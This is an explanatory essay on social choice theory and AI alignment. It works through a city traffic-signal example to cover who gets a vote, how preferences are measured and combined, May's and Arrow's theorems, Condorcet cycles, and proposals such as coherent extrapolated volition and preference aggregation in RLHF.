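# Whose values should a society-wide automated system embody? Voting, social choice and the collective will

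## What does it mean to build a system that carries out the collective will?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of ways to combine individual preferences or judgments into a collective decision. Elections are its best-known subject, but its results apply to any such method. That includes an automated system, meaning software that makes or carries out decisions affecting a whole population, if the system is supposed to do what the people want.

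A city might hand its traffic signals to such a system, which would set the length of every green light at every junction. Long green phases on the main roads shorten car journeys, longer crossing times protect pedestrians, and holding traffic back at the edge of the centre keeps exhaust out of the streets where people live. No setting is best for all three, so the city has to tell the system what to put first: short journeys (J), safety (S) or clean air (C). The mayor could decide this herself, but suppose she instead tells the contractor to find out what the people want and build the system accordingly.

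### Decisions before and after the vote

Before the contractor can begin, someone must make three decisions, which *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing is the question of whose wishes count. Residents' wishes presumably do, but commuters from outside the city wait at the same lights, and children too young to vote breathe the same air. Measurement is the question of what to ask these people, or whether to ask them at all. The city could hold a vote, run a survey, or infer what people want from how they already drive. Aggregation is the question of how to combine the answers, since they will differ.

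Baum points out that designers have to settle all three before the process can run, because any procedure for settling them already contains an answer. For example, a referendum on who may vote needs a list of voters, and women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum uses this as part of a case against social choice as an ethics for AI. Even for someone who rejects that case, it is hard to dispute that a designer who proposes to let the machine work out the answers has still chosen how it will do so.

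Baum's list ends with an aggregate view, which must still be turned into instructions for a signal controller. Suppose the city learns that its residents rank safety first, clean air second and short journeys third. The safest setting may well be a red light in every direction, all day. To choose a more practical setting, the engineers need to know how many minutes of delay residents will accept to prevent one injury, and a ranking doesn't include that number. If nobody asked the voters for it, the engineers will have to choose it themselves.

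A ballot is whatever a voter hands in, such as a single name, a set of acceptable options or a grade for each option. Most of the theory uses ballots that rank the options, and it assumes that each ranking is complete and consistent, so a voter who puts J above S and S above C also puts J above C. A preference profile is the full list of every voter's ranking. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into a winner or a set of winners. A social ordering is a single complete and consistent ranking of the options attributed to the group as a whole. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from the preferences of many people, likewise separates procedures that pick a winner from procedures that produce a full ranking. The difference matters to the city because a system that knows only the people's top priority cannot choose between two signal timings that are equally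 safe.

### Two options

Suppose the city drops clean air from the list and asks only whether short journeys or safety should come first. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, set out four conditions that a fair rule might have to meet. It must give a definite result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible combination of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. It must treat the options alike, so that the result flips if every voter changes sides. And it must respond to votes in the right direction, so that if safety is tied or ahead and one person moves towards it, safety wins outright. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

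That result is stronger than it may look. Three voters who must each pick one of two options can produce eight combinations of votes. A rule can assign either option, or a tie, to each combination. The counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* therefore gives 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible rules for these three people, and only one of them passes May's test.

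*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a presentation that borrows May's title, sets out the short proof roughly as follows. Because voters are interchangeable, only the totals matter. Suppose the totals are equal and the rule picks safety. If every voter changes sides, the rule must pick short journeys. But the totals haven't changed, so it must also pick safety, which is a contradiction. Equal totals must therefore produce a tie. A one-vote lead is a tie plus one vote, and the responsiveness condition makes the side with the extra vote win. Larger leads follow by adding votes one at a time.

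Each familiar alternative to majority rule has a drawback. Counting one official's vote twice treats voters unequally. Keeping the present signal timings unless two thirds of voters want a change favours one option over the other, though a community may have reasons to do this, as when a jury starts from a presumption of innocence. Requiring unanimity can leave the result unchanged even when many votes shift, since 60 against 40 and 99 against 1 both count as no decision.

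May's theorem has limits even for choices between two options. The ballots record which side a voter takes but not how much the voter cares. The theorem also takes the two options as given, although somebody had to remove clean air from the list to leave only two.

### Three options

Now put clean air back and ask 100 citizens to rank all three aims.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
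|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Short journeys (J) | Safety (S) | Clean air (C) |
| 35 | Clean air (C) | Safety (S) | Short journeys (J) |
| 25 | Safety (S) | Clean air (C) | Short journeys (J) |

Plurality, the rule that most people know, counts only first choices. Short journeys win with 40 votes, ahead of clean air with 35 and safety with 25, even though the other 60 voters all put short journeys last.

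Instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its ballots to the voter's next choice, and repeats this until an option has a majority. Here it eliminates safety in the first round. Safety's 25 supporters rank clean air second, so clean air gains their ballots and beats short journeys by 60 to 40.

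Under the Borda count, each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Safety gets 50 points from its supporters and one from each of the other 75 voters, for a total of 125. Clean air gets 95 and short journeys 80.

Another method compares the options two at a time. An option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons is a Condorcet winner. Safety beats short journeys by 60 to 40 and clean air by 65 to 35, so it is the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner. The head-to-head results rank safety first, clean air second and short journeys third, which is the reverse of the ranking by first choices.

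Each of the three aims has won under a rule that a reasonable person could defend, with honest votes and a correct count. Short journeys have the largest group of committed supporters. Clean air has a majority once the aim with the fewest first choices is eliminated. Safety is nobody's last choice and would beat either rival in a straight vote, though someone who distrusts compromises may object that only a quarter of the citizens wanted it most.

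May's conditions do not settle which rule to use when there are more than two options. May thought they did, arguing that if the group's choice between each pair is known, its choice from a longer list follows. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who gave social choice theory its modern form, objected in a passage that Hansen quotes. The inference works only if the choices between pairs form a consistent order, which May's conditions do not guarantee. Arrow added that with more than two options many methods satisfy the conditions, including plurality and the Borda count, which adds up ranks. So in the city, one rule that satisfies May's conditions puts short journeys first and another puts them last.

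Cutting the list back to two aims does not help, because the result then depends on who chooses the two. If a committee keeps the two aims with the most first choices, clean air beats short journeys in a majority vote that meets May's conditions, even though 65 of the 100 citizens prefer safety to clean air.

The city's electorate is invented, with numbers chosen to make the rules disagree, so it doesn't show how often real electorates divide this way. Having more options does give the rules more room to disagree. *Voting Rules* (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), a set of notes for a Harvard course, constructs another electorate of 100 voters, this time with five options. Plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting produce three different winners, and the Condorcet winner is a fourth option. The margins are thin, with the Borda winner ahead of the Condorcet winner by 247 points to 244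 but losing to it head to head by 49 votes to 51.

The contractor therefore can't follow the instruction "Do what the people want" until somebody attaches a rule to it. Stanford's chapter rightly treats the choice of rule as a value judgment, since whoever picks the rule for these 100 citizens also decides the city's priority.

### From Condorcet to machines that learn from people

Manning (2025) writes in *A tour of social choice theory* that until the eighteenth century people chose methods of counting votes mainly by intuition. This is broadly right, although Ramon Llull (c. 1235–1315) had already proposed decision by pairwise majorities, and Nicolas Cusanus (1401–1464) a variant of the Borda count. Sustained study began in France with Jean-Charles de Borda, a mathematician and naval officer, and the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher.

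Condorcet and Borda disagreed about how to represent a group's opinion. Condorcet counted how many one-on-one contests a candidate wins, while Borda's points in effect add up the votes the candidate receives across all of those contests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats each of the others, but she beats her closest rival by only 11 votes to 10. That rival wins another contest 21 to 0 and finishes ahead on Borda points, 44 to 38. Theorists still disagree about which of the two should be elected.

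Condorcet's essay of 1785 also contains one result that supports majority voting and another that shows a problem with it. The first, his jury theorem, concerns questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If each juror judges independently and is right more often than not, the majority is more reliable than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. Three jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority about 65 per cent of the time. The theorem would help the city decide which signal plan will cause fewer collisions, provided that the voters are better than chance. It would not help the city rank safety against clean air if no independent fact makes one ranking correct. The second result, his paradox, is that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even though every individual ranking is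 consistent. This is called a majority cycle. The 100 citizens could not produce one, however they were divided among the three rankings in the table, because a cycle among three options requires each option to be some voter's last choice, and nobody puts safety last.

For a century and a half afterwards, Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll), the economist Duncan Black and others compared the properties of particular procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes how Arrow, in 1951, instead started with requirements that a procedure might have to meet, such as always yielding a social ordering, and asked which procedures meet them. He proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets every requirement on a short and plausible list.

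Proposals for machines that act on collective preferences came later, and at first they made little reference to social choice theory. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which a superintelligent system would act on what people would want if they were as intelligent as the system. He argued for this partly on grounds of fairness, writing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Around the same time, Colin Allen, Wendell Wallach and colleagues described "bottom-up" machine ethics, in which a system learns its standards from the people around it, somewhat as a child does. Both proposals must combine many people's views into one, which makes them social choice procedures. Baum searched both literatures for any treatment of social choice and found only one brief discussion,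 from 2010.

Language models have since made the question a practical one. Developers adjust these systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's expressed preferences among its outputs, or with constitutional AI, in which people supply a list of general principles. People disagree about both the preferences and the principles, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should look to social choice theory for ways to combine their input.

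## Who should have a vote, and which of their preferences should count?

Before a voting rule can be applied, somebody has to decide who can vote. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many complained that commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. A second referendum could not have settled the complaint, because somebody would first have had to decide who could vote in that one, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

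Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering paper on the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group has to exist before democracy can start. The American democratic theorist Robert Dahl agreed that democratic ideas yield no definite answer. The Swedish philosopher Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, thinks both gave up too early. He separates democracy as a decision method, such as an election, from democracy as an ideal of how power should be distributed, which people can use to judge the method. An ideal can include a principle about who belongs in the electorate. People can then use argument and evidence to assess whether the Stockholm suburbs satisfy that principle, without having to vote on it. Similarly, utilitarians aim to maximise well-being but don't use that aim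 to work out what well-being is.

This stops the regress in theory, but somebody still has to apply the principle, and others will dispute the result. Arrhenius suggests in a footnote that everyone might ideally vote on what counts as being affected, since reasonable people will disagree about it, but he grants that nobody could hold such a vote. So whoever builds the city's traffic system has to draw up the first electoral roll without a mandate, and can only offer reasons for their choices.

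### Affected or subjected?

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, lists three main answers to the question of who should have a vote: everyone a decision affects, everyone subject to it, or people who share national, social or cultural ties. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, rejects a view close to the third, that a community's existing membership cannot be criticized on democratic grounds. On that view, he points out, a country where one person in a thousand can vote is as democratic as one where every adult can, and women could not have demanded the vote in the name of democracy.

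In 1970, Dahl stated the first answer, the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Arrhenius makes this more exact by saying that a decision affects a person if its possible outcomes differ in value for her, and that her influence should grow with the size of the difference. This deals with an objection from the political theorist David Miller, who argued that nobody can know whom a decision affects before knowing its outcome. Suppose one signal plan benefits the city centre by 10 units and harms a suburb by 10, while another benefits the centre by 5 and leaves the suburb as it was. The suburb has 10 units at stake whichever plan wins, so Arrhenius would count it as affected either way, while Miller would say it is affected only if the first plan wins.

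Influence need not mean a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to ridicule the principle by asking whether a woman and her four suitors should vote on whom she marries, since her choice affects all of them. Arrhenius replies that she can have a veto while the suitors have only the right to plead their case. The reply works, but the principle alone doesn't determine which effects matter or how much influence each one earns, and Arrhenius leaves both questions for later work. *Democracy as Approximation* (Ovadya, 2024) lists an equal voice for everyone affected and a voice in proportion to the effect as two separate democratic ideals. In the city, these ideals conflict when one resident lives above a busy junction and another crosses it once a month.

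Goodin takes the principle much further. He would include anyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda, which means a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. He thinks including too many people does no harm, since those with no interest at stake will vote at random and so make no difference. But random votes cancel out only on average. If four billion people with no stake in the city's traffic lights voted by tossing coins, chance alone would typically give one side a lead of about 50,000 votes, enough to overturn the residents' verdict in most cities.

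The all-subjected principle gives a say to those whom the law binds. Arrhenius names Dahl's later work among its sources. Electorates may grow well beyond their present size under this principle, although some of its supporters hope they will not. A tourist who spends two weeks a year in South Africa has to obey its law while she is there. Anyone else would face prosecution if they went there and broke it, so on a natural reading the law binds everybody. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, adds that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan acts of terrorism, even if those foreigners never enter the country.

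The all-subjected principle can also be too narrow. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant within 40 kilometres of Copenhagen, and Danes had hardly any influence over the site, although an accident could have harmed them badly. Swedish safety rules did not bind them, so the principle would have excluded them from the decision. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) imagines a worse case, in which Americans vote to hold a nuclear test where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico.

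Both principles would give the vote to more foreigners than any state does now. Goodin explains territorial electorates as a rule of thumb that once worked. Neighbours dealt with one another more often, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty than strangers did, so living nearby was a fair sign of having a stake. Proximity has become a less reliable sign as states and firms have gained the power to affect people far away.

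The two principles can give different answers about who should have a vote on a traffic system. A commuter waiting at a red light is subject to the system wherever she lives, while a family downwind of the queue breathes the exhaust but has no signal to obey. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory and argues that theorists should settle the electorate together with where and to whom the decisions apply and which issues are on the agenda. This seems the right approach for automated systems. A city can roughly list the people its traffic lights affect, but the developer of a general AI model used all over the world has no such list, and every new use of the model adds people who would belong on it.

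### Children, future people, animals and AI systems

Children are both affected by collective decisions and subject to them, but states deny them the vote because of doubts about their competence. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. One remedy is to give parents extra votes to cast for their children. Goodin suspects that grandparents would cast these votes more disinterestedly.

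Future people cannot vote. The all-subjected principle gives them little claim to a say, because they can repeal the laws they inherit, although they cannot undo a changed climate. The all-affected principle clearly includes them, but guardians represent people less well the further in the future those people live. With two children each and a new generation every 30 years, a person alive today would have 1,024 descendants in the generation living 300 years from now. (Goodin prints 256, which is the figure for eight generations, not ten.) Nobody can take a parent's interest in so many strangers, each of whom has about as many other ancestors alive today. Goodin therefore prefers legal duties to future people, perhaps enforced by a Commissioner for the Future, and he regards these duties as limits on what a present majority may decide.

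Animals have interests but no legal duties, so only the all-affected principle would give them a vote. *Defining the demos* (2012) offers a reason not to give them one. It treats democracy as people acting together, so only agents can belong to the electorate, and not everything with interests is an agent. The question then becomes what voters may do to those outside the electorate. Conitzer and colleagues suggest instead that designated people represent animals and small children when developers collect feedback for an AI system. Such a representative would have to guess, since researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain but, as Baum observes, do not know what it is like to be a cow.

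Unlike the other groups, AI systems can be copied. If a program qualifies for a vote, each copy presumably does too, and its owner can make more copies than there are people. Baum finds both possible responses troubling. Giving every copy a vote could let the copies control the process. Refusing them votes because they would win resembles the reasoning of apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid the choice by never building machines that deserve standing. Neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle helps here, because both count individuals, and whoever runs the software decides how many copies exist.

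### Reasons for counting everyone

Baum finds three justifications in the AI literature for consulting a large electorate. The procedural one is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that programmers have no right to impose their own ethics on everyone else. The second is that designers who don't want to make ethical judgments, or don't trust themselves to, can abstain and leave them to society. The third is that crowds are wise, so a system that draws on many people will make better choices.

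Condorcet's jury theorem supports the third. Suppose 101 voters face a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when at least 51 voters are. On average, 101 × 0.55, or about 55.6, voters are right, and the standard deviation, the typical spread around that average, is √(101 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. Since 51 is roughly one standard deviation below the average, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

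The result depends heavily on voters judging independently. Suppose 10 of the 101 voters copy a commentator who is also right 55 per cent of the time, while the other 91 judge for themselves. Every voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is now right only about 75 per cent of the time. If 30 copy him, the figure falls to about 55 per cent, because the bloc of 30 decides almost every vote. Voters who read the same newspapers can have the same effect without deliberately copying anyone, and so can a campaign that sets out to shape opinion.

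Voters' competence matters just as much. If each of the 101 voters is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, so when voters share a prejudice, a larger electorate is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Arrhenius points out that someone who values democracy for its accuracy should admit voters according to their chance of being right, whether or not the decision affects them. The wisdom of crowds therefore supports counting everyone only where everyone is likely to make the decision more accurate.

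Baum notices a further tension between this justification and the procedural one. Claiming that crowds get better results requires a standard of "better" from outside the crowd, and the procedural argument was meant to avoid such standards. The tension is mild for factual questions, because the results can be checked, for example by counting collisions at a junction. Conitzer and colleagues likewise tie the expected gain in accuracy to questions of truthfulness. They also expect broad consultation to be fairer and to win wider acceptance, neither of which requires a correct answer.

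### Can designers leave the ethics to society?

Baum thinks the abstention argument fails outright because designers must still decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each choice can change what the machine does. If a driver cares about the environment but drives fast, a self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. Designers could easily build either car and claim that it reflected her true view. The choice matters, since a study that Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how such a car was programmed.

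Inconsistency of this kind is common. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The annual discount rates, which measure how much less people value a benefit for each year they must wait, ranged from minus 6 per cent, meaning people valued future benefits more than present ones, to infinity, meaning they gave future benefits no value. The studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of the spread seems to come from the methods of measurement, so an engineer who picks a method also largely decides how much the future will count.

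Baum concludes that the procedural argument is weak too, and that designers might as well consider building in an ethical view of their own choosing, such as maximising the welfare of all sentient beings. This goes too far, because he concedes that deferring to society can reduce how much designers impose. In one of his own examples, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it most, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. If so, some procedures are better than others, even though designers must choose whichever one is used. Designers who build in a theory of welfare face similar choices, since they must decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it, and they also impose the theory itself.

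However, a designer who gives every resident one vote can defend that choice to the losing side only if she made it without knowing who would lose. Once she has seen the 100 citizens' ballots, choosing a rule means choosing the winner. Fixing the voter roll, the question and the rule before collecting any answers makes those choices harder to abuse, though it does not make them neutral.

### Wants, judgments and informed wants

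A resident may want short journeys for herself and still judge that the city should put safety first. If a ballot only has her rank the three aims, it is unclear whether she should rank them by what she would like or by what she thinks the city should do. A similar problem arises when people rate a language model's answers. Developers ask them which answer better fits a criterion such as helpfulness, then call the result a preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that this confuses a judgment about one standard with what a person wants all things considered.

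A system can infer what people want from their behaviour instead of asking them, but it needs a theory of how the two are related. Machine learning usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β × U(c)). Here U(c) is the choice's expected utility, a number for how much the person values what it is likely to bring, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Suppose a driver takes the fast route rather than the clean one 73 per cent of the time. The formula then implies that β times the difference in utility is about 1, so she may strongly prefer the fast route but choose carelessly, or slightly prefer it and choose carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people err systematically, for example by weighing losses more heavily than gains.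 They cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that the driver is trying to get what she likes least.

Another option is to count what people would want if they were better informed. The most ambitious version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which imagines people who are as intelligent as a superintelligent system and "had grown up farther together". He expected other people to be a force for niceness, so he wanted the extrapolation to include social life rather than model who someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell. "Coherent" means that the system is to act on wishes that converge once people have thought them through.

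The proposal is attractive because many disagreements rest on ignorance. If the 40 citizens who put clean air last learned what exhaust does to their lungs, some would probably rank it higher. But Baum finds large gaps in the plan. Yudkowsky gives standing to "humankind" without saying whether that includes murderers, infants or people not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that large parts of humanity may have base or evil preferences, which more intelligence might not remove.

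The proposal also lacks a rule for combining the extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. That requires a scale of strength that works across people, which he did not supply. Baum adds that some people will not trade certain values for anything else. If one person would never permit heavy pollution and another would never restrict driving, a machine that measured strength could find two infinitely strong preferences in conflict. Baum found only one discussion of social choice in this literature, a brief one in Nick Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010). No rule would be needed if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, but nobody has shown that they would.

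Reflection may not improve a person's views. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Most people would consider this view worse than whatever he believed before. One philosopher is little evidence about the rest of humanity, but his case shows that designers make a contestable ethical choice when they choose to extrapolate people's views and decide how long the process should run and whether people reflect alone or together.

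### Wants that may not deserve full weight

Some preferences look suspect even when they are sincere and well informed. People who have gone without something for a long time often stop wanting it, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. A family that has lived beside a ring road for twenty years may rank clean air last because they have given up hope of it, while people in a leafy suburb rank it first. A system that weighed both rankings at face value would direct exhaust to the ring road, and its operators could use the residents' own votes to justify this. Discounting adaptive preferences is also risky, because an official who is allowed to decide that poor people don't know what they want can override anything they ask for. A more modest response is to show the family what other districts have obtained and then ask again, so that the decision remains theirs.

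Other preferences concern how someone else lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these external preferences and argued against counting them alongside what people want for their own lives. If a resident votes for a tram stop that she will use, and her neighbour votes against it because he dislikes the people who live there, counting both votes lets his contempt reduce her share of a public service. Arrhenius uses a milder case, in which a person is so disgusted by someone else's reading or sex life that his well-being really suffers. He should still have no power over the other person's choices. This conflicts with a simple version of the all-affected principle, and Arrhenius takes it to show that harm to well-being cannot be the right measure of who is affected.

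Excluding all external preferences would also exclude many admirable ones. A childless voter who wants safe crossings near schools has a preference about other people's lives, and so does anyone who votes on behalf of future generations. The neighbour's vote is objectionable because it denies others equal standing, but a machine cannot detect that from a ballot. This is one reason democracies often protect certain rights by keeping them off the ballot instead of inspecting voters' motives.

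### Fair principles or negotiated norms

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed a different target in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Because people will go on disagreeing about morality, he looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, instead of the one true moral theory. He considers three ways to find them: identifying values that different moral traditions already share, perhaps human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their place in society; and combining people's views through social choice.

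Under the second route, people in the city would choose signal timings without knowing whether they would be drivers, wheelchair users or children with asthma. Many would probably insist on a minimum crossing time at every junction, even if they now put short journeys first. This removes some of the bias from people's present advantages, but it does not guarantee a single answer, because cautious people and risk-takers may still choose differently.

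Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that a system serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, sometimes on the spot, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value for another. Adding up these preferences may therefore track neither welfare nor what is morally acceptable. They would align each AI system with norms for its social role that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed on. Society would then have many systems under different standards instead of one machine maximising the preferences of all humanity.

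This fits ordinary practice. People expect a judge to be impartial and a doctor to keep secrets, and they don't poll the public before each case. It also makes the task smaller, since agreeing on how a traffic controller should behave is easier than agreeing on how to live. But "everyone with a stake" is the all-affected principle again, so it is still hard to say who qualifies, and negotiators need a way to decide when they cannot agree. The 100 citizens might well accept that ambulances go first and that every junction needs a safe crossing. They would still disagree about how many minutes of delay cleaner air is worth, and someone would have to combine their answers.

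## Can many rankings be combined into one consistent set of goals?

Suppose the city's negotiators fail and somebody has to combine the citizens' rankings. This was possible with the 100 ballots in the earlier table, because majorities put the aims in a consistent order: safety, then clean air, then short journeys. A year later the city asks again and receives these ballots.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
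|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Short journeys (J) | Safety (S) | Clean air (C) |
| 35 | Safety (S) | Clean air (C) | Short journeys (J) |
| 26 | Clean air (C) | Short journeys (J) | Safety (S) |

Now 65 citizens prefer short journeys to safety, 74 prefer safety to clean air, and 61 prefer clean air to short journeys. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever aim the city puts first, there is another that at least 61 citizens prefer.

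### What a cycle does to a system that follows the majority

Suppose the contractor programs the system to compare its current priority with an alternative every night, and to switch whenever a majority prefers the alternative. Starting from short journeys, it switches to clean air, then to safety, then back to short journeys. The system repeats this cycle indefinitely, although at least 61 citizens support each switch.

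The contractor could instead stop once every aim has been compared, but then the order of comparison decides the result. If short journeys are compared with safety first, short journeys win and then lose to clean air. If safety is compared with clean air first, safety wins and then loses to short journeys. If clean air is compared with short journeys first, clean air wins and then loses to safety. The aim introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the city's priority. An engineer could do this without noticing, for instance by comparing the aims in alphabetical order, which would make short journeys the priority.

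Agendas have even more power when options can vary in several ways at once. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters prefer options closer to their own ideal and no option beats all the others, a chain of majority votes can typically lead from any option to any other. For example, suppose three districts share 100 units of road money, and each votes for whatever gives it more. They start with 33, 33 and 34. The first and second districts vote for 50, 50 and 0, then the first and third vote for 70, 0 and 30. Finally, the first and second vote for 98, 1 and 1. A majority approved each step, but the first district ends up with nearly everything. The second district could have prevented this by looking ahead and refusing the first deal, but a program that only compares two divisions at a time would carry out the whole sequence.

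Arrow originally required a consistent social ordering because he wanted collective choices to be rational in the way individual choices are. The economist James Buchanan objected that a group is not a person and need not behave like one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow later gave a better reason, which Charles Plott developed: the final choice should not depend on the path taken to it. This reason applies even if the idea of a group mind is absurd, because citizens have an interest in not letting the order in which options are considered decide the outcome.

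### Arrow's theorem

Comparing pairs by majority is only one way to combine rankings, but Arrow's theorem applies to every other way too.

To state his conditions, we number the voters from 1 to *n*. We write *x* R<sub>i</sub> *y* if voter *i* ranks option *x* at least as high as *y*, and *x* P<sub>i</sub> *y* if she ranks it strictly higher. A rule *f* turns the profile ⟨R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>n</sub>⟩ into a ranking R for the whole group, and P is the strict part of R. Asterisks mark a second profile and the group ranking that *f* produces from it.

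| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule can handle any combination of rankings. | *f* gives a result for every list ⟨R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>n</sub>⟩ of orderings. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties. | For all *x*, *y*, *z*: *x* R *y* or *y* R *x*; and if *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z*. |
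| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks *x* above *y*, so does the group. | If *x* P<sub>i</sub> *y* for every *i*, then *x* P *y*. |
| Non-dictatorship | No voter's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no voter *d* such that, in every profile and for all *x* and *y*, *x* P<sub>d</sub> *y* implies *x* P *y*. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends on the voters' rankings of those two alone. | If, for every *i*, R<sub>i</sub> and R\*<sub>i</sub> order *x* and *y* the same way, then R and R\* order *x* and *y* the same way. |

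Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions.

Each condition looks modest. Arrow justified unrestricted domain by noting that people choose a rule before they know what the voters will want. The contractor, likewise, must finish the software before the ballots arrive. Three voters ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 13<sup>3</sup>, or 2,197, profiles, and the rule must produce a result for each. Non-dictatorship is weak enough to allow a rule that gives two people all the power. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails whenever majorities cycle.

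Independence is the hardest condition to grasp, and the Borda count shows how a voting rule can break it. On the new ballots, safety wins with 109 points, ahead of short journeys with 104 and clean air with 87. If safety's 35 supporters then read a report on exhaust filters and move clean air from second place to last, short journeys rise to 139 points and overtake safety, which stays at 109. Yet no voter has changed how they rank safety against short journeys. Short journeys also win if clean air is removed from the ballot, because the Borda count with two options is a majority vote, which short journeys win by 65 to 35.

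Arrow's condition compares two sets of rankings over the same list of options, so strictly it doesn't cover deleting an option. Arrow's own example, a candidate who dies after the polls close, seems to mix the two cases, and the philosopher Bengt Hansson argued that Arrow had confused his condition with another one. Arrow's second argument was that nobody can observe people's preferences about unavailable options, but that doesn't justify ignoring clean air, which was on the ballot.

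The political scientist Gerry Mackie illustrated this objection with the American presidential election of 2000. Voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln had no bearing on whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. But Ralph Nader was a candidate, and Arrow's condition also excludes opinions of him from the comparison. Mackie is right that "irrelevant" is a loaded word. Iain McLean offers a better defence of the condition, arguing that rules without it are open to gross manipulation because voters can help a favourite by ranking its rivals insincerely.

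### Why no rule meets all five conditions

In the proof, a bloc of voters is decisive if, for any two options *x* and *y*, the city must rank *x* above *y* whenever every member of the bloc does. By weak Pareto, all 100 citizens together are a decisive bloc. The proof shows that any decisive bloc of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive bloc. Repeating the argument shrinks the bloc to one person, who is a dictator.

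The proof first shows that a bloc that gets its way on one pair of options against everyone else gets its way on every pair. Suppose the city ranks *x* above *y* whenever the bloc does and everybody else disagrees. Now suppose there is a third option *z*, the bloc ranks the three in the order *x*, *y*, *z*, and everybody else puts *y* first, with *x* and *z* in either order. The city must rank *x* above *y*, because the bloc gets its way on that pair, and *y* above *z*, because everybody does. To be consistent, the city must then rank *x* above *z*. The voters outside the bloc could have ranked *x* and *z* either way, and by independence the position of *y* doesn't affect how the city ranks those two. So the bloc always gets its way on *x* over *z*. Repeating the argument with the options in different roles extends the result to the remaining pairs.

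Suppose the 74 citizens in the second electorate who prefer safety to clean air are a decisive bloc, so the city ranks safety above clean air. The city must also compare short journeys with clean air.

- If it ranks short journeys higher, the 39 voters in the first row have got their way against the other 61. By the lemma they are decisive.
- If it doesn't, clean air is at least level with short journeys. Safety is above clean air, so consistency puts safety above short journeys. Only the 35 voters in the second row want that, so they are decisive.

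Either way, a smaller bloc is decisive. Unrestricted domain allows the same pattern of rankings for any decisive bloc, however we split it in two, so we can repeat the argument until the decisive bloc is a single voter.

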